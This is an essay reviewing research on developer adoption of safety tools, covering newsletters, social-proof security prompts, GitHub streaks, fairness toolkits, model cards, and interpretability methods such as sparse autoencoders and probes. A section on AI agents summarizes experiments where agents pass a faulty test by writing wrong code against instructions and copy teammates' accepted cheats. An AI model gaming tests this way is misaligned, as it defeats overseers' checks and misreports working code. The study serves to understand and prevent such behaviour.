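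Nobody picked the tools or the dates at random, so the researchers had to estimate how many people would have used each tool without the newsletter. They based the estimate on the tool's use over the previous six months, the use of more than 10,000 other tools at Google, and the usual drop in use at weekends. They compared this estimate with the actual number of daily users in the three weeks after the issue appeared. The researchers disguised most of the tools' names in the paper.

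| Tool | Purpose | Extra daily users | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SandboxManager | Sets up a complete system for testing | −2.4 | −15% |
| UIDiff | Compares a web page before and after a code change | 1.2 | 26% |
| EstimateResources | Checks whether a server job will fit on its machines | 8.3 | 58% |
| Coverage | Measures how much of the code the tests cover | 9.1 | 68% |
| EmulatorSettings | Starts a simulated Android phone | 15 | 80% |
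| ChangeTimeZone | Converts on-call schedules between time zones | 2.7 | 111% |
| PatchSearch | Searches past code changes | 14 | 152% |
| clang-format | Formats code in several languages | 138 | 189% |
| iblaze | Rebuilds a program whenever its code changes | 264 | 378% |
| VerifyDetermBuild | Helps find out why builds are slow | 12 | 1,000% |
| PythonFormatter | Tidies Python code | 63 | 1,710% |
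| GenerateDoc | Writes documentation | 28 | 5,233% |

Use rose for 11 of the 12 tools. It fell for SandboxManager, but by so little that the change may have been chance. The paper classes SandboxManager, UIDiff and Coverage as quality-assurance tools, and they had three of the four smallest percentage changes. The fourth was EstimateResources, which is also meant to catch a problem before it happens. None of the 12 is a security scanner, but these four are the most like safety tools.

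The percentages exaggerate some of the differences because they depend on how many users a tool already had. GenerateDoc would otherwise have had about one user every two days, so 28 more was an enormous percentage increase. Coverage would have had about 13 a day, so the same gain would have been a much smaller percentage. Coverage gained more users than ChangeTimeZone did, but even by that count the three quality-assurance tools were among the five with the worst results.

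The effort of setup may explain part of this. UIDiff's author was surprised by how little the newsletter had helped, and blamed the amount of information developers had to collect and the settings they had to choose before they could tell whether the tool was useful. EstimateResources also blames a slow setup. A developer can try a code formatter on one file and see the result at once, and this difference fits Rogers's claim that people adopt things more readily when they can try them easily.

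It doesn't explain Coverage, which its author considered simple enough to describe in a few lines. Coverage usually runs automatically, and the researchers counted only the times a developer ran it by hand, which most developers had little reason to do. SandboxManager's author gave another explanation, that developers might not need the tool on the day they read about it and would have to remember it later. Many safety tools have the same problem. Three quality-assurance tools are too few to tell whether a preventive purpose makes a tool harder to promote.

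The study tests awareness, not prestige. The newsletter advertised tools rather than the people who used them, and developers gained no standing by following its advice. The study probably understates how much awareness matters, because only 47% of the developers surveyed at Google's headquarters usually saw an issue in their restroom. But Murphy-Hill, Smith and colleagues don't claim that the newsletter leads to long-term adoption. Use of iblaze and the two formatters, which developers need every day, stayed high after the issue came down, but use of GenerateDoc, PatchSearch and VerifyDetermBuild, which they need only occasionally, dropped off.

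The paper contains one small test of prestige. About four months before the newsletter's issue on iblaze, a well-known Google developer shared a post about the tool. The peak number of daily users rose from 20 to 36, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from ordinary variation. The newsletter then added 264. The post reached only one person's followers, while the newsletter was posted in restrooms across the company, so the gap may be due to audience size rather than to prestige having little effect.

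Respected developers may have had more influence over what the newsletter covered. Its editors turned down tools that had too few users, and some rejected authors complained that they couldn't get users without publicity. The editors also had doubts about GenerateDoc, so its authors collected testimonials from influential developers, and the issue went ahead. Similarly, a senior engineer who likes a scanner might do more good by persuading whoever controls the company's publicity or default settings than by persuading colleagues one at a time.

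### Recommendations from people and programs

Brown's *Digital Nudges for Encouraging Developer Actions* describes an experiment in which students and professionals worked in pairs on data analysis tasks. The researchers examined 142 occasions when one partner suggested a tool to the other. It made no significant difference how polite or persuasive the suggestion was, how pressed for time the pair were, or how easily the partner could see the tool. The only factor that mattered was the partner's receptiveness, which the researchers judged from signs of desire and familiarity.

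If this holds for scanners, training enthusiasts to argue better won't achieve much. They would do better to recommend the scanner when a colleague has just spent a day hunting for a fault it would have found.

Brown also tried a program that posted simple tool recommendations on 52 GitHub projects. Only 4% of the recommendations succeeded, and most of the developers' responses were negative. Brown attributes this to the lack of social context and the recommendations' poor fit with developers' work. Because the program had both faults, the result can't show how much a human recommender would have helped.

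### Telling people what their friends do

*Increasing Security Sensitivity With Social Proof* (Das, Kramer and colleagues, 2014) reports a randomized experiment on 50,000 Facebook users. Each person saw one of eight announcements about three optional security features: alerts about new logins, a form of two-factor login, and Trusted Contacts, which let people name friends who could vouch for them if they lost access to their account. Seven of the eight announcements mentioned the person's friends.

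In Futurum's *Using Psychology to Increase Online Security*, two of the researchers later gave examples of the wording. The ordinary announcement was roughly that Facebook offered extra security settings, while a social one might be that 108 of your friends use them. Showing people how many friends used the settings led 37% more of them to look at them.

Social announcements increased adoption only because they led more people to look at a feature. Among those who looked, people who had seen a social announcement were no more likely to adopt the feature than people who had seen the ordinary one. For example, if 10% of people look after seeing the ordinary announcement and a fifth of those adopt, overall adoption is 2%. With the social announcement, 13.7% look and a fifth of those adopt, so overall adoption is 2.7%. This resembles the earlier findings on Windows and Copilot CLI, where other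 people mattered most at the start.

Messages that don't mention friends can have an effect of about this size. *Driving 2FA Adoption at Scale* (Golla, Ho and colleagues, 2021) tested prompts to turn on two-factor login in further experiments on Facebook, with an average of 622,419 people in each. Emphasizing the user's own responsibility for security increased clicks to start the setup by more than 30%, explaining how two-factor login works by nearly 30%, and adding the user's name by 26.5%. These figures count clicks, whereas the 37% counts people who looked at a feature, so they don't show which message is best. They do suggest that a company should compare "your colleagues use this scanner" with a clear explanation of what the scanner does, and not just with a dull notice.

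All of these people were consumers. The effect on curiosity probably carries over to engineers, who hear about more tools than they can try and can use their colleagues' choices to narrow them down. Those choices may be even more informative for engineers than for Facebook users, because a teammate's scanner has been running on the same code. The effect on adoption is less likely to carry over, because a Facebook user can switch on login alerts and forget about them, while an engineer who adopts a scanner has to keep reading its warnings. If social messages mainly get people to look at a tool, a company that relies on them could find that many engineers try it but few keep using it.

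### When early adopters put others off

Friends who use a security feature can also discourage people from using it. *The paranoia-disaffiliation hypothesis*, by Sauvik Das, one of the researchers behind the Facebook experiment, describes a related analysis, published in 2015, of how people's use of two-factor login depended on their friends' use of it. The vast majority of people were less likely to use it when some of their friends did than when fewer did. The relationship turned positive only when many friends used it.

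This study analyzed existing behavior, so it can't establish cause. But homophily probably isn't the explanation, because it would normally produce the opposite pattern.

Das thinks the reason is how others see early adopters, who are often unusually worried about security. Others consider them "nutty" or "paranoid" and conclude that the feature isn't meant for people like themselves. He cites research by Gaw and colleagues on encrypted email at work, in which people thought a colleague was paranoid for encrypting messages that didn't need it, such as one about lunch. He calls his explanation a hypothesis because no randomized experiment had tested it.

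The analysis doesn't contradict the experiment, in which mentioning friends helped, because the experiment changed what people knew about their friends, not how many of those friends used the features. A number like 108 also makes a feature look normal, rather than something only one unusually cautious friend would use.

Das reports in *How Us Shady Geeks Put Others Off Security* that the discouraging effect was absent for Trusted Contacts, a feature people can't use without involving their friends. Choosing someone to vouch for you shows trust, so it is less likely to look paranoid. In his talk *Social Cybersecurity*, Das concludes more broadly that security systems spread better when other people can see them in use and take part in them. Other engineers can see code review happening and take part in it, which they can't do with a scanner that someone runs alone.

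The stigma is probably weaker among engineers, because knowing about security is a professional skill. But it still exists. The open-source contributor who wanted to leave security to lawyers and "process freaks" saw the people who do it much as Das's Facebook users did. If the first person on a team to use a scanner is also the person who objects to every release, their example may put colleagues off. A manager might do better to start with a well-liked engineer who has ordinary views about security. Announcing the share of engineers who use the scanner would also be unwise, at least while it is as low as one in ten.

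### Removing a public score

Until May 2016, GitHub displayed two counters on each developer's public profile, one for the number of days in a row they had contributed and one for their longest such streak. GitHub then removed both without warning. In *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020) compared the activity of 433,138 developers before and after the removal.

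Long streaks became rarer after the change. Among streaks that reached 14 days, 4.4% of those begun in early 2016 exceeded 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those begun in early 2017. The counters had apparently also encouraged token work. During streaks of at least 60 days, developers made only one contribution on 36% of days before the change and 32% afterward. Such days were most common toward the end of a streak, when developers had the most to lose by missing a day. Among developers who had kept up a streak of at least 20 days, the weekend share of contributions fell only slightly, from 24.3% to 24.0%.

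The researchers suspect that contributions made to save a streak were rarely worth much, although they didn't measure quality.

They also conclude that the counters had led developers to imitate each other. Before the change, 38.6% of developers with a streak of at least eight days had a mutual follower who also had one. A year later, 26.5% did. Some of this drop would have happened without any imitation, because streaks had become rarer. If streaks had occurred at random, the figure would have fallen from 17.9% to 14.0%.

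Before the change, developers with streaks of at least 32 days were about nine times as likely as chance would predict to have a mutual follower with a streak that long. Afterward they were about ten times as likely, which gives no sign that imitation weakened. The correlation between connected developers fell by about half for these long streaks but stayed the same for eight-day ones. The later figures cover only 12 months of streaks, while the earlier ones seem to cover each developer's whole history. The evidence that the score changed individual behavior is much stronger than the evidence that it worked through peers.

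Recognition doesn't fully explain even the change in individual behavior, because developers could also use the counters to track private goals. The sample included more than 1,600 developers who had signed up for challenges to code for 100 days in a row. Many gave up their streaks right after the counters disappeared, but others carried on and stopped almost exactly at 100 days. GitHub also left a calendar of daily activity on each profile, so visitors could still see how active a developer had been.

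A company that published a leaderboard of security scans would risk the same kind of token work, with engineers running scans and never reading the results. Counting fixed warnings would be better, but it would reward engineers for choosing trivial warnings or editing code just enough to make a warning disappear. Recognition is safest when it is hard to earn without doing something useful, which is also why npm badges backed by automatic checks were more informative than the others. A company could, for example, credit engineers who find and repair a serious fault before release, but such faults are rare, and engineers who write careful code will have fewer to find.

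### AI agents that copy a cheat

When AI agents write much of the code, the value of tests and scanners depends partly on what the agents do when a check gets in their way. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on whether agents copy each other's cheating.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions were not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task couldn't be completed. An honest agent submitted correct code or reported the problem, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer to pass the faulty test.

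Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Agents in teams could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

These figures come from the OpenAI model Vaid used for most of the experiments, and results for other models varied widely. With GPT-4.1, 9% of agents cheated when the record held no accepted cheat, and 86% did when it held one. The figures for GPT-5.6 Terra were 17% and 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

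Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may treat the accepted label as permission, or they may simply learn from the cheat how to pass a test that every correct solution fails. There is evidence for both. Agents with an empty record, and so no teammates' code to copy, cheated in 4 of 68 cases. That rose to 30 of 68 when they read one sentence explaining that code gets accepted if it passes the visible tests. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

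That still left most agents copying a cheat that they knew had been punished, which suggests they wanted the method. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one cheated anyway. It didn't seem to matter much whose cheat it was. An anonymous snippet of cheating code raised the number of lone agents who cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60, and attributing the snippet to a successful teammate made no further difference. (Agents did copy a teammate's cheat somewhat more often than one presented as their own earlier attempt, by 84 to 72 out of 84.)

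Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came before the cheat was labeled as accepted in the record. Without that label, one warning in the team's chat cut the number of cheaters from 61 to 12 out of 80, and two warnings cut it to 2. Once the cheat had been labeled as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Agents that share a company's code have a similar record in the code already merged. If one agent silences a security warning and a reviewer approves the change, later agents may see both how to do the same and apparent permission to do it. A careless approval could then do much more harm than the one fault it lets in. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see.

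No people took part, so these results aren't evidence about why engineers do or don't use safety tools. Vaid likens the agents' behavior to that of people following group norms, but similar behavior can have different causes. An engineer might copy a colleague's shortcut to fit in, to save time, or because the colleague is senior. The agents had no careers or lasting reputations among teammates to protect, and language models readily reuse solutions they find in their instructions and files. The 94% figure can't be used to estimate how many engineers would skip a scanner after watching a colleague skip it.

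### The missing test of prestige

None of these experiments randomized the prestige that professional engineers get for using a safety tool. The newsletter publicized tools, the Facebook experiment changed what people knew about their friends, and GitHub removed a score that rewarded activity of any kind. Brown's research plan came closer. It included recommending Error Prone, a static analysis tool, to GitHub developers through several kinds of message, including some that mention colleagues' use and some that other people can see. But an engineer may agree to a public request without gaining prestige from it.

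A direct test would give every team the same scanner, already set up, and the same account of a serious fault it had caught. In a random half of the teams, a respected senior engineer would publicly credit the person who ran the scan. In the other half, the account would leave out the name and the person would be thanked privately. Every team would know that the scanner exists and works, so any difference in uptake would come from the public credit. The researchers would need to track continued use and whether serious faults get fixed, as well as first use, because the GitHub streaks suggest that public credit can increase activity without improving the work.

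A third group of teams could get the private version, plus help that made the scanner less of a burden, such as an engineer who removed false alarms before anyone else saw them. This would allow a comparison with the effect of reducing friction.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 20% of engineers would try the scanner anyway, and public credit would raise that to 30%. If engineers decided independently, the researchers would need about 290 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But teammates influence each other and share a manager, so their choices are likely to be correlated. With teams of eight and a modest correlation of 0.1, each group would need about 490 engineers, or 62 teams. Three groups would require nearly 1,500 engineers, which only a large company could supply.

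## Studies of machine-learning practitioners

A security scanner's warning points to a line of code, and the developer can usually check whether it is right. Tools for inspecting machine-learning models often require more judgment. A tool might explain a prediction or compare a model's errors across groups of people, but the user has to decide whether anything is wrong. The studies of how practitioners make these judgments date mostly from 2020 to 2024 and provide little evidence about today's language models. They mostly cover ordinary industry teams, not the companies that build the most advanced models.

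### Trusting a tool because it is popular

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists could find problems in a model using SHAP and InterpretML, two popular interpretability tools. Both chart how much each fact about a person, such as age or education, raises or lowers a prediction.

The model used 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers had tampered with the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, a mistake people make when filling in missing values. The charts then showed a spike in income at 38. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company each got the data, the model, one of the tools and a set of questions, including one about age and income.

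Only four of the 11 noticed anything odd about age. On average they spotted 2.5 of the six problems in the exercise, yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike, couldn't explain it, and decided that it made sense because the chart clearly showed it. Another reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". A third hadn't fully understood SHAP's numbers but trusted them partly because the tool was popular. (Two participants had the opposite reaction and relied on the tool too little, because its explanations weren't clear enough.)

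The effort of setup can't explain these results, because the researchers had already set up the tools. In the security studies, other people's use of a tool seemed to help developers discover and try it. Here, participants seem to have relied on a tool's popularity instead of checking what it showed. But that conclusion rests on remarks by a few participants. A better test would tell half the participants that an unfamiliar tool is popular and tell the rest that the same tool is new.

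In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, the researchers showed about half of them charts with scrambled labels, so that the least important facts appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. About two-thirds of all respondents rated its readiness favorably. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores meant on the chart for a single person's prediction, and 1.9% could do so for each of the other two kinds of chart.

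Approving a model in a survey has no consequences, so people may be more careful at work. Some respondents may have answered carelessly, although the researchers had already removed 56 responses with repeated or meaningless text. People who had worked with machine learning for longer gave the model lower deployment ratings. A company that promotes an interpretability tool without teaching people to read its charts could therefore increase both use of the tool and misplaced confidence.

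### What model cards leave out

A model card is a document published with a model that describes how its developers trained it, what it is for and where it fails. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) studied the cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In October 2022, only 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

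| Section of the card | Filled in, all cards | Filled in, 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers who adopted model cards mostly skipped the sections that would warn users about problems. Those sections were also becoming rarer, which Liang and colleagues interpret as a growing reluctance to discuss limitations.

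Developers' reluctance may be part of the explanation, but there are other plausible ones. Hugging Face's own research found that the limitations section was one of the two hardest to write, and completing the evaluation section requires running an evaluation. The number of models on the site was also doubling every 22 weeks. If many of the new developers were hobbyists, the average model card could get worse without any developer becoming more reluctant.

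The environmental sections show how much a default can increase adoption. Of the 639 cards that had one, 542 seem to have got it from software that builds a model and writes part of its card automatically. Without that software, only 97 cards, or 0.3% of all the cards, would have had the section. As with scanners that run by default, the section's presence doesn't show that the developers cared about the figures.

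The researchers also tested whether better model cards attract users. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a very short card or none, spending about 40 minutes on each. They compared these models' downloads over the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models. Among the 16 models that got their cards in the second week of the study, downloads rose by 29%, with a 95% interval of 10.6% to 47.5%. Among the 26 that got theirs a week earlier, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as for the comparison models.

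Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier group. This isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell within the three weeks after both sets of cards went up, and the comparison models were tracked over the same holiday. With so few models, chance could easily account for much of the difference.

Even if the 29% figure is accurate, it doesn't show that being honest about limitations increases downloads. Each new card added many kinds of information at once, and users may have wanted only the instructions. A developer who wants more downloads could write at length about training and still leave the limitations section blank.

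### Fairness tools without a passing score

A fairness toolkit is software that measures whether a model treats some groups of people worse than others, for example by making more mistakes about women than about men. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked on AI ethics at technology companies. One had recommended such toolkits to engineers, who wanted to know what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. Often there was no clear answer in law or in the research.

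This friction differs from that caused by a scanner's false alarms, because an engineer can accept that a toolkit's measurement is correct and still not know whether to act on it. Madaio, Chen and colleagues point out in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* that general-purpose toolkits and checklists can also be too vague for a particular product.

A clear target could also narrow the harms that practitioners consider. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) ask whether toolkits get practitioners to think about harms that fairness measurements don't cover. For instance, a team could make a lending model equally accurate for men and women without asking whether the loans will ruin the borrowers. Balayn and colleagues call for policies that address practitioners' organizational constraints, which better software alone wouldn't remove.

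Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies (*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, 2020). The practitioners wanted to use it at points where their teams already paused work, much as developers want scanner warnings during code review. But they worried that teams would do the minimum needed to tick each box, and one warned that numerical requirements would be easy to game. Teams using the final checklist therefore define their own fairness criteria and discuss possible harms. This makes the checklist harder to game, but it doesn't provide the number that some engineers asked for. The study didn't test whether the checklist made any product fairer.

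Some product teams may not know that help exists. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a team at their company that worked on responsible AI. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the finding from security research that developers often don't know what tools are available.

### Who loses standing by raising a concern

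Witschey and colleagues found that developers who thought security tools brought prestige were more likely to use them. Fairness work seems more likely to lower people's standing, at least when it slows a product down. A participant in the checklist workshops said that, with no set point for raising concerns, the only way to raise them was to be "this annoying squeaky wheel". Others worried about their careers. One had heard senior employees tell a room full of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about the consequences, and remarked that this was easy for them to say.

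The contrast with security may be partly an illusion, because running a scanner doesn't usually delay a launch, whereas the people in these studies often asked for changes that would delay one. Security engineers who block releases may be just as unpopular.

Ali and colleagues found that ethics workers mostly met with goodwill. Their coworkers said they were happy to help, but then had no time before a launch. Companies judged employees on launches and on numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and the benefits of ethics work were hard to express in those terms. Frequent reorganizations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, also broke up the relationships that ethics workers depended on.

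One interviewee, called Dave in the study, had started his company's work on AI ethics. He left because he expected to be the one who discovered a serious problem just before a launch, with no protection if he spoke up. Interviewees said that such pressure is worst for people from marginalized groups, who are often also the most committed to the work. The interviews can't show how often careers suffer. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements, so the study may have missed some of the worst cases. But people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk.

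Some ethics workers protect their standing by changing how they present their work. One rarely says "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offers to help them make a better product. Others try to make automated tools as easy to use as possible. These approaches seem sensible, but they favor problems that are easy to measure or that also hurt the product. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) argues that practices such as model cards risk legitimizing quantified work at the expense of people's lived experience. If so, an employee who explains how the product mistreats people like them may not gain the respect that an engineer might get for inventing a fairness metric.

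Much of the other work is informal. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) found that practitioners go beyond their job descriptions to explain fairness to people in other roles and help them agree on what to expect from evaluations. Where promotions depend on launches, practitioners may get little credit for this work.

A formal procedure can make it socially easier to raise concerns. Participants in the checklist workshops compared it to a "big red button" that anyone could press without being labeled a troublemaker. One said that once there was a checklist for accessibility (making products usable by people with disabilities), it didn't matter if only one person asked for a review, and teams began delaying releases over accessibility problems, which they had never done before. Madaio, Stark and colleagues also cite research in which nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns after hospitals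 introduced surgical checklists.

This suggests that mandates may work partly through social motives, by giving people who already care an excuse to act. An engineer who is afraid to look difficult may willingly run a required check and report what it finds, because colleagues can blame the rule. The security survey fits this to some extent, since superiors' expectations were among the strongest predictors of tool use when considered alone.

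### The case that power decides

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers about ethical concerns they'd had with their own work. They collected 115 survey responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The concerns went well beyond machine learning and included weapons, privacy and advertising. Widder and colleagues conclude that even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns, and that research should help engineers gain power, not just notice problems.

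After several highly publicized crane accidents, one interviewee found a fault in a simulation used for crane safety. His employer investigated at once and traced the fault to a data entry error. On another project, a client wanted him to write software that rounded the locations of properties, which would have wrongly denied some people flood insurance. When he suggested flagging borderline cases for another look, the client told him she didn't care. His manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work, and he quit.

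The same man noticed both problems, cared about them and raised them. The outcomes differed because fixing the crane simulation served his employer's interests, while the client saw nothing to gain from changing the insurance software. Better tools, more conscientious colleagues or a stronger sense of professional duty would probably not have changed the outcome in the insurance case.

Personal circumstances also affect who can risk objecting. One interviewee could go without a paycheck because he had life insurance money from his father's death. Another pointed out that immigrants whose visas depend on their jobs may have very little time to find new work before they have to leave the country. If so, engineers who stay silent may care as much as those who speak up.

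If power decides, engineers will act on findings that they can fix themselves, while findings that threaten revenue or a launch date will go nowhere without a manager's approval. Persuading more engineers to use safety tools would then mostly increase the number who know about problems they can't fix. Many developers do seem to work on things they are uneasy about. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a 2024 survey of 421 developers, more than half of whom had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. (Some of them may have seen the problem only afterward, when it was too late to use whatever power they had.)

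The main weakness of the argument is that Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns. Their study can show that motive isn't enough, but not that it is unimportant, because engineers who never noticed a problem or didn't care had little reason to respond. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene for ethical reasons but often didn't realize how many ethical decisions they were making. More power wouldn't help developers who don't notice these decisions.

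Having the power to act on a finding isn't enough either. Facebook's developers presumably could have fixed the issues that Infer found in its nightly scans, but they fixed almost none until the warnings moved into code review. Power probably matters most for findings that take a lot of work to act on, while friction matters more for the many small faults that one engineer could fix in an afternoon.

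Colleagues can also give employees more power over managers. One interviewee thought that managers take an ultimatum more seriously when they could lose a large group of employees. Peer influence might therefore matter more for getting managers to act on a tool's findings than for spreading the tool. But close relationships can keep people quiet. Some respondents found it harder to object because their boss was friendly, and one interviewee found it easier to challenge his manager because working remotely had made them less close.

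### What this suggests for language-model tools

Like the security interviews, these studies can't show which reasons for adoption matter most, but they do suggest that different tools for language models will run into different problems. Besides evaluations, teams that build products on these models can use tracing software and guardrails. Tracing software records each step a product takes, including the prompts it sends to the model and the answers it gets back. A guardrail checks those prompts or answers and blocks the ones that break a rule.

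Tracing should be the easiest to spread, because it helps engineers find out why a product failed, which they need to do anyway. But they may not check the records for signs of harm. Guardrails can run by default, but customers will complain when one blocks a harmless request, and nobody will notice most of the harm it prevents. A team may therefore keep its guardrail on but loosen the rules until it rarely blocks anything.

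Evaluations, like fairness toolkits, require someone to decide what score is good enough. A team might avoid that decision by using a well-known public test, even one that has little to do with what its customers do, much as some of the data scientists trusted SHAP because it was popular. If the team writes its own test and the product does badly a week before launch, the engineers may need a manager's permission to act on the result. They would be in a stronger position if, before anyone ran the test, the company had agreed on a minimum score and on who could stop the launch.

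## Interpretability tools inside AI companies

Interpretability is a good test of how much prestige helps a safety tool get adopted. Many researchers admire it for its own sake because it treats AI models as something new for science to explain. But a company that builds an interpretability tool into its product has to pay to run it every time a customer sends a message, and whoever approves the budget has little reason to care how elegant the tool is.

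A tool can get research attention, meaning that researchers study it and try to improve it, without anyone using it for safety. Safety use includes audit use, which means examining a model with the tool before release, and production use, which means running the tool on customers' requests. Prestige alone does not put a tool into production. Researchers were most excited about sparse autoencoders, but Google put probes, a much less exciting tool, into its Gemini models.

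### How the two tools work

As a language model processes text, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations, some of which come from neurons, the model's simplest units. Anthropic (2023) argued that studying what makes each neuron respond often fails to show what a model is doing, because many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones.

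A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate the concepts that are mixed together in a model's activations. It learns to describe the activations using a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at once, and to reconstruct the original activations from that description. Researchers don't choose the features in advance, so they work out what each one means by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

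A probe is much simpler, but someone has to decide in advance which property it should detect. The most basic kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activations by a weight learned from labeled examples and adds up the results. A high total means the property is probably present. Running the probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes its activations anyway.

A sparse autoencoder might therefore reveal something nobody thought to look for, while a probe detects only what it was built to detect, so it isn't surprising that autoencoders attracted more excitement.

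### From excitement to disappointment

Anthropic's 2023 paper impressed people well outside the field. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, written for general readers, presented it as the first real look inside an AI. Google DeepMind's interpretability team mainly aimed to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study how they work. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, sparse autoencoders were the field's "hot topic" for a year and a half, yet few researchers rigorously compared them with simpler methods. Most studies measured things like how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed the activations, which can improve without making the tool more useful.

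In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared detectors on a practical task, identifying prompts from users who want something harmful. They trained them on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the test prompts used jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's refusals) that weren't in the training data. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a dangerous request that the user only wanted repeated in capital letters. The team hoped a detector built from a few meaningful features would ignore accidental patterns in the training data and work better on unfamiliar prompts.

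Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. One using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probes on unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when the team gave them the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding information needed for the task.

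The autoencoder did help the team find flaws in their data. For example, the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a detector could have learned to recognize the formatting instead of harmfulness. The team fixed this before the comparison, so the autoencoder may have improved the probes that outperformed it. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could detect such flaws about as well.

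Smith and colleagues stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders, although they kept using them for some purposes. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) announced a broader change. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, wrote that it had been disappointed by progress toward fully reverse-engineering models. The team would now choose tasks with measurable results, such as discovering a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. It would try the simplest methods first, including probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those failed.

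### Did prestige get ahead of usefulness?

Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had "over-invested" in sparse autoencoders. Prestige could explain this, since the method spread quickly before anyone had shown that it beat the alternatives. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results repeatedly misled the team at first, then disappeared when the autoencoders were compared with a strong, simple method. The team found this discouraging because they "really wanted SAEs to win!" Like the data scientists who trusted SHAP partly because it was popular, experts can expect too much of a tool that everyone around them uses.

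But the researchers had reasons besides prestige to want the method to succeed. They had put a lot of work into it, and many of them believed it could make AI safer. Pursuing it could also have been a sensible gamble. A method with a 5% chance of making models fully understandable may deserve more effort than one that is certain to help a little. The gamble failed, but that doesn't settle whether it was sensible. Nanda still thinks it was right to find out how much the ambitious approach could achieve.

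DeepMind's team also changed its approach after seeing the results. That fits the pattern in studies of Windows and Microsoft's coding agent, where other people had more influence on whether someone started using the software than on whether they continued. But Nanda called on other researchers to take the same approach, and some may do so because a well-known team did, without examining the evidence. A decline in research on sparse autoencoders therefore wouldn't prove that researchers had judged them by their usefulness.

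The negative results are also not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both DeepMind's comparison and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate test, which was also negative. Sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data built with known features. Artificial data may differ from a real model's activations in ways that matter, but this check can't be run on a real model because nobody knows its true features.

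### The case for understanding whole models

Some researchers think the pessimism is premature and that it was a mistake to give up on neurons. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. Cammarata had helped find some of the early evidence for superposition, and now thinks the field misread it. In an image model whose last layer had seemed almost unreadable, standard design improvements made 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

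The essay also estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job (counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately). Many that seem to have several unrelated jobs have expanded from one idea to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself". The 90% figure depends on what researchers count as one job and how weak an activation must be for them to ignore it. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis.

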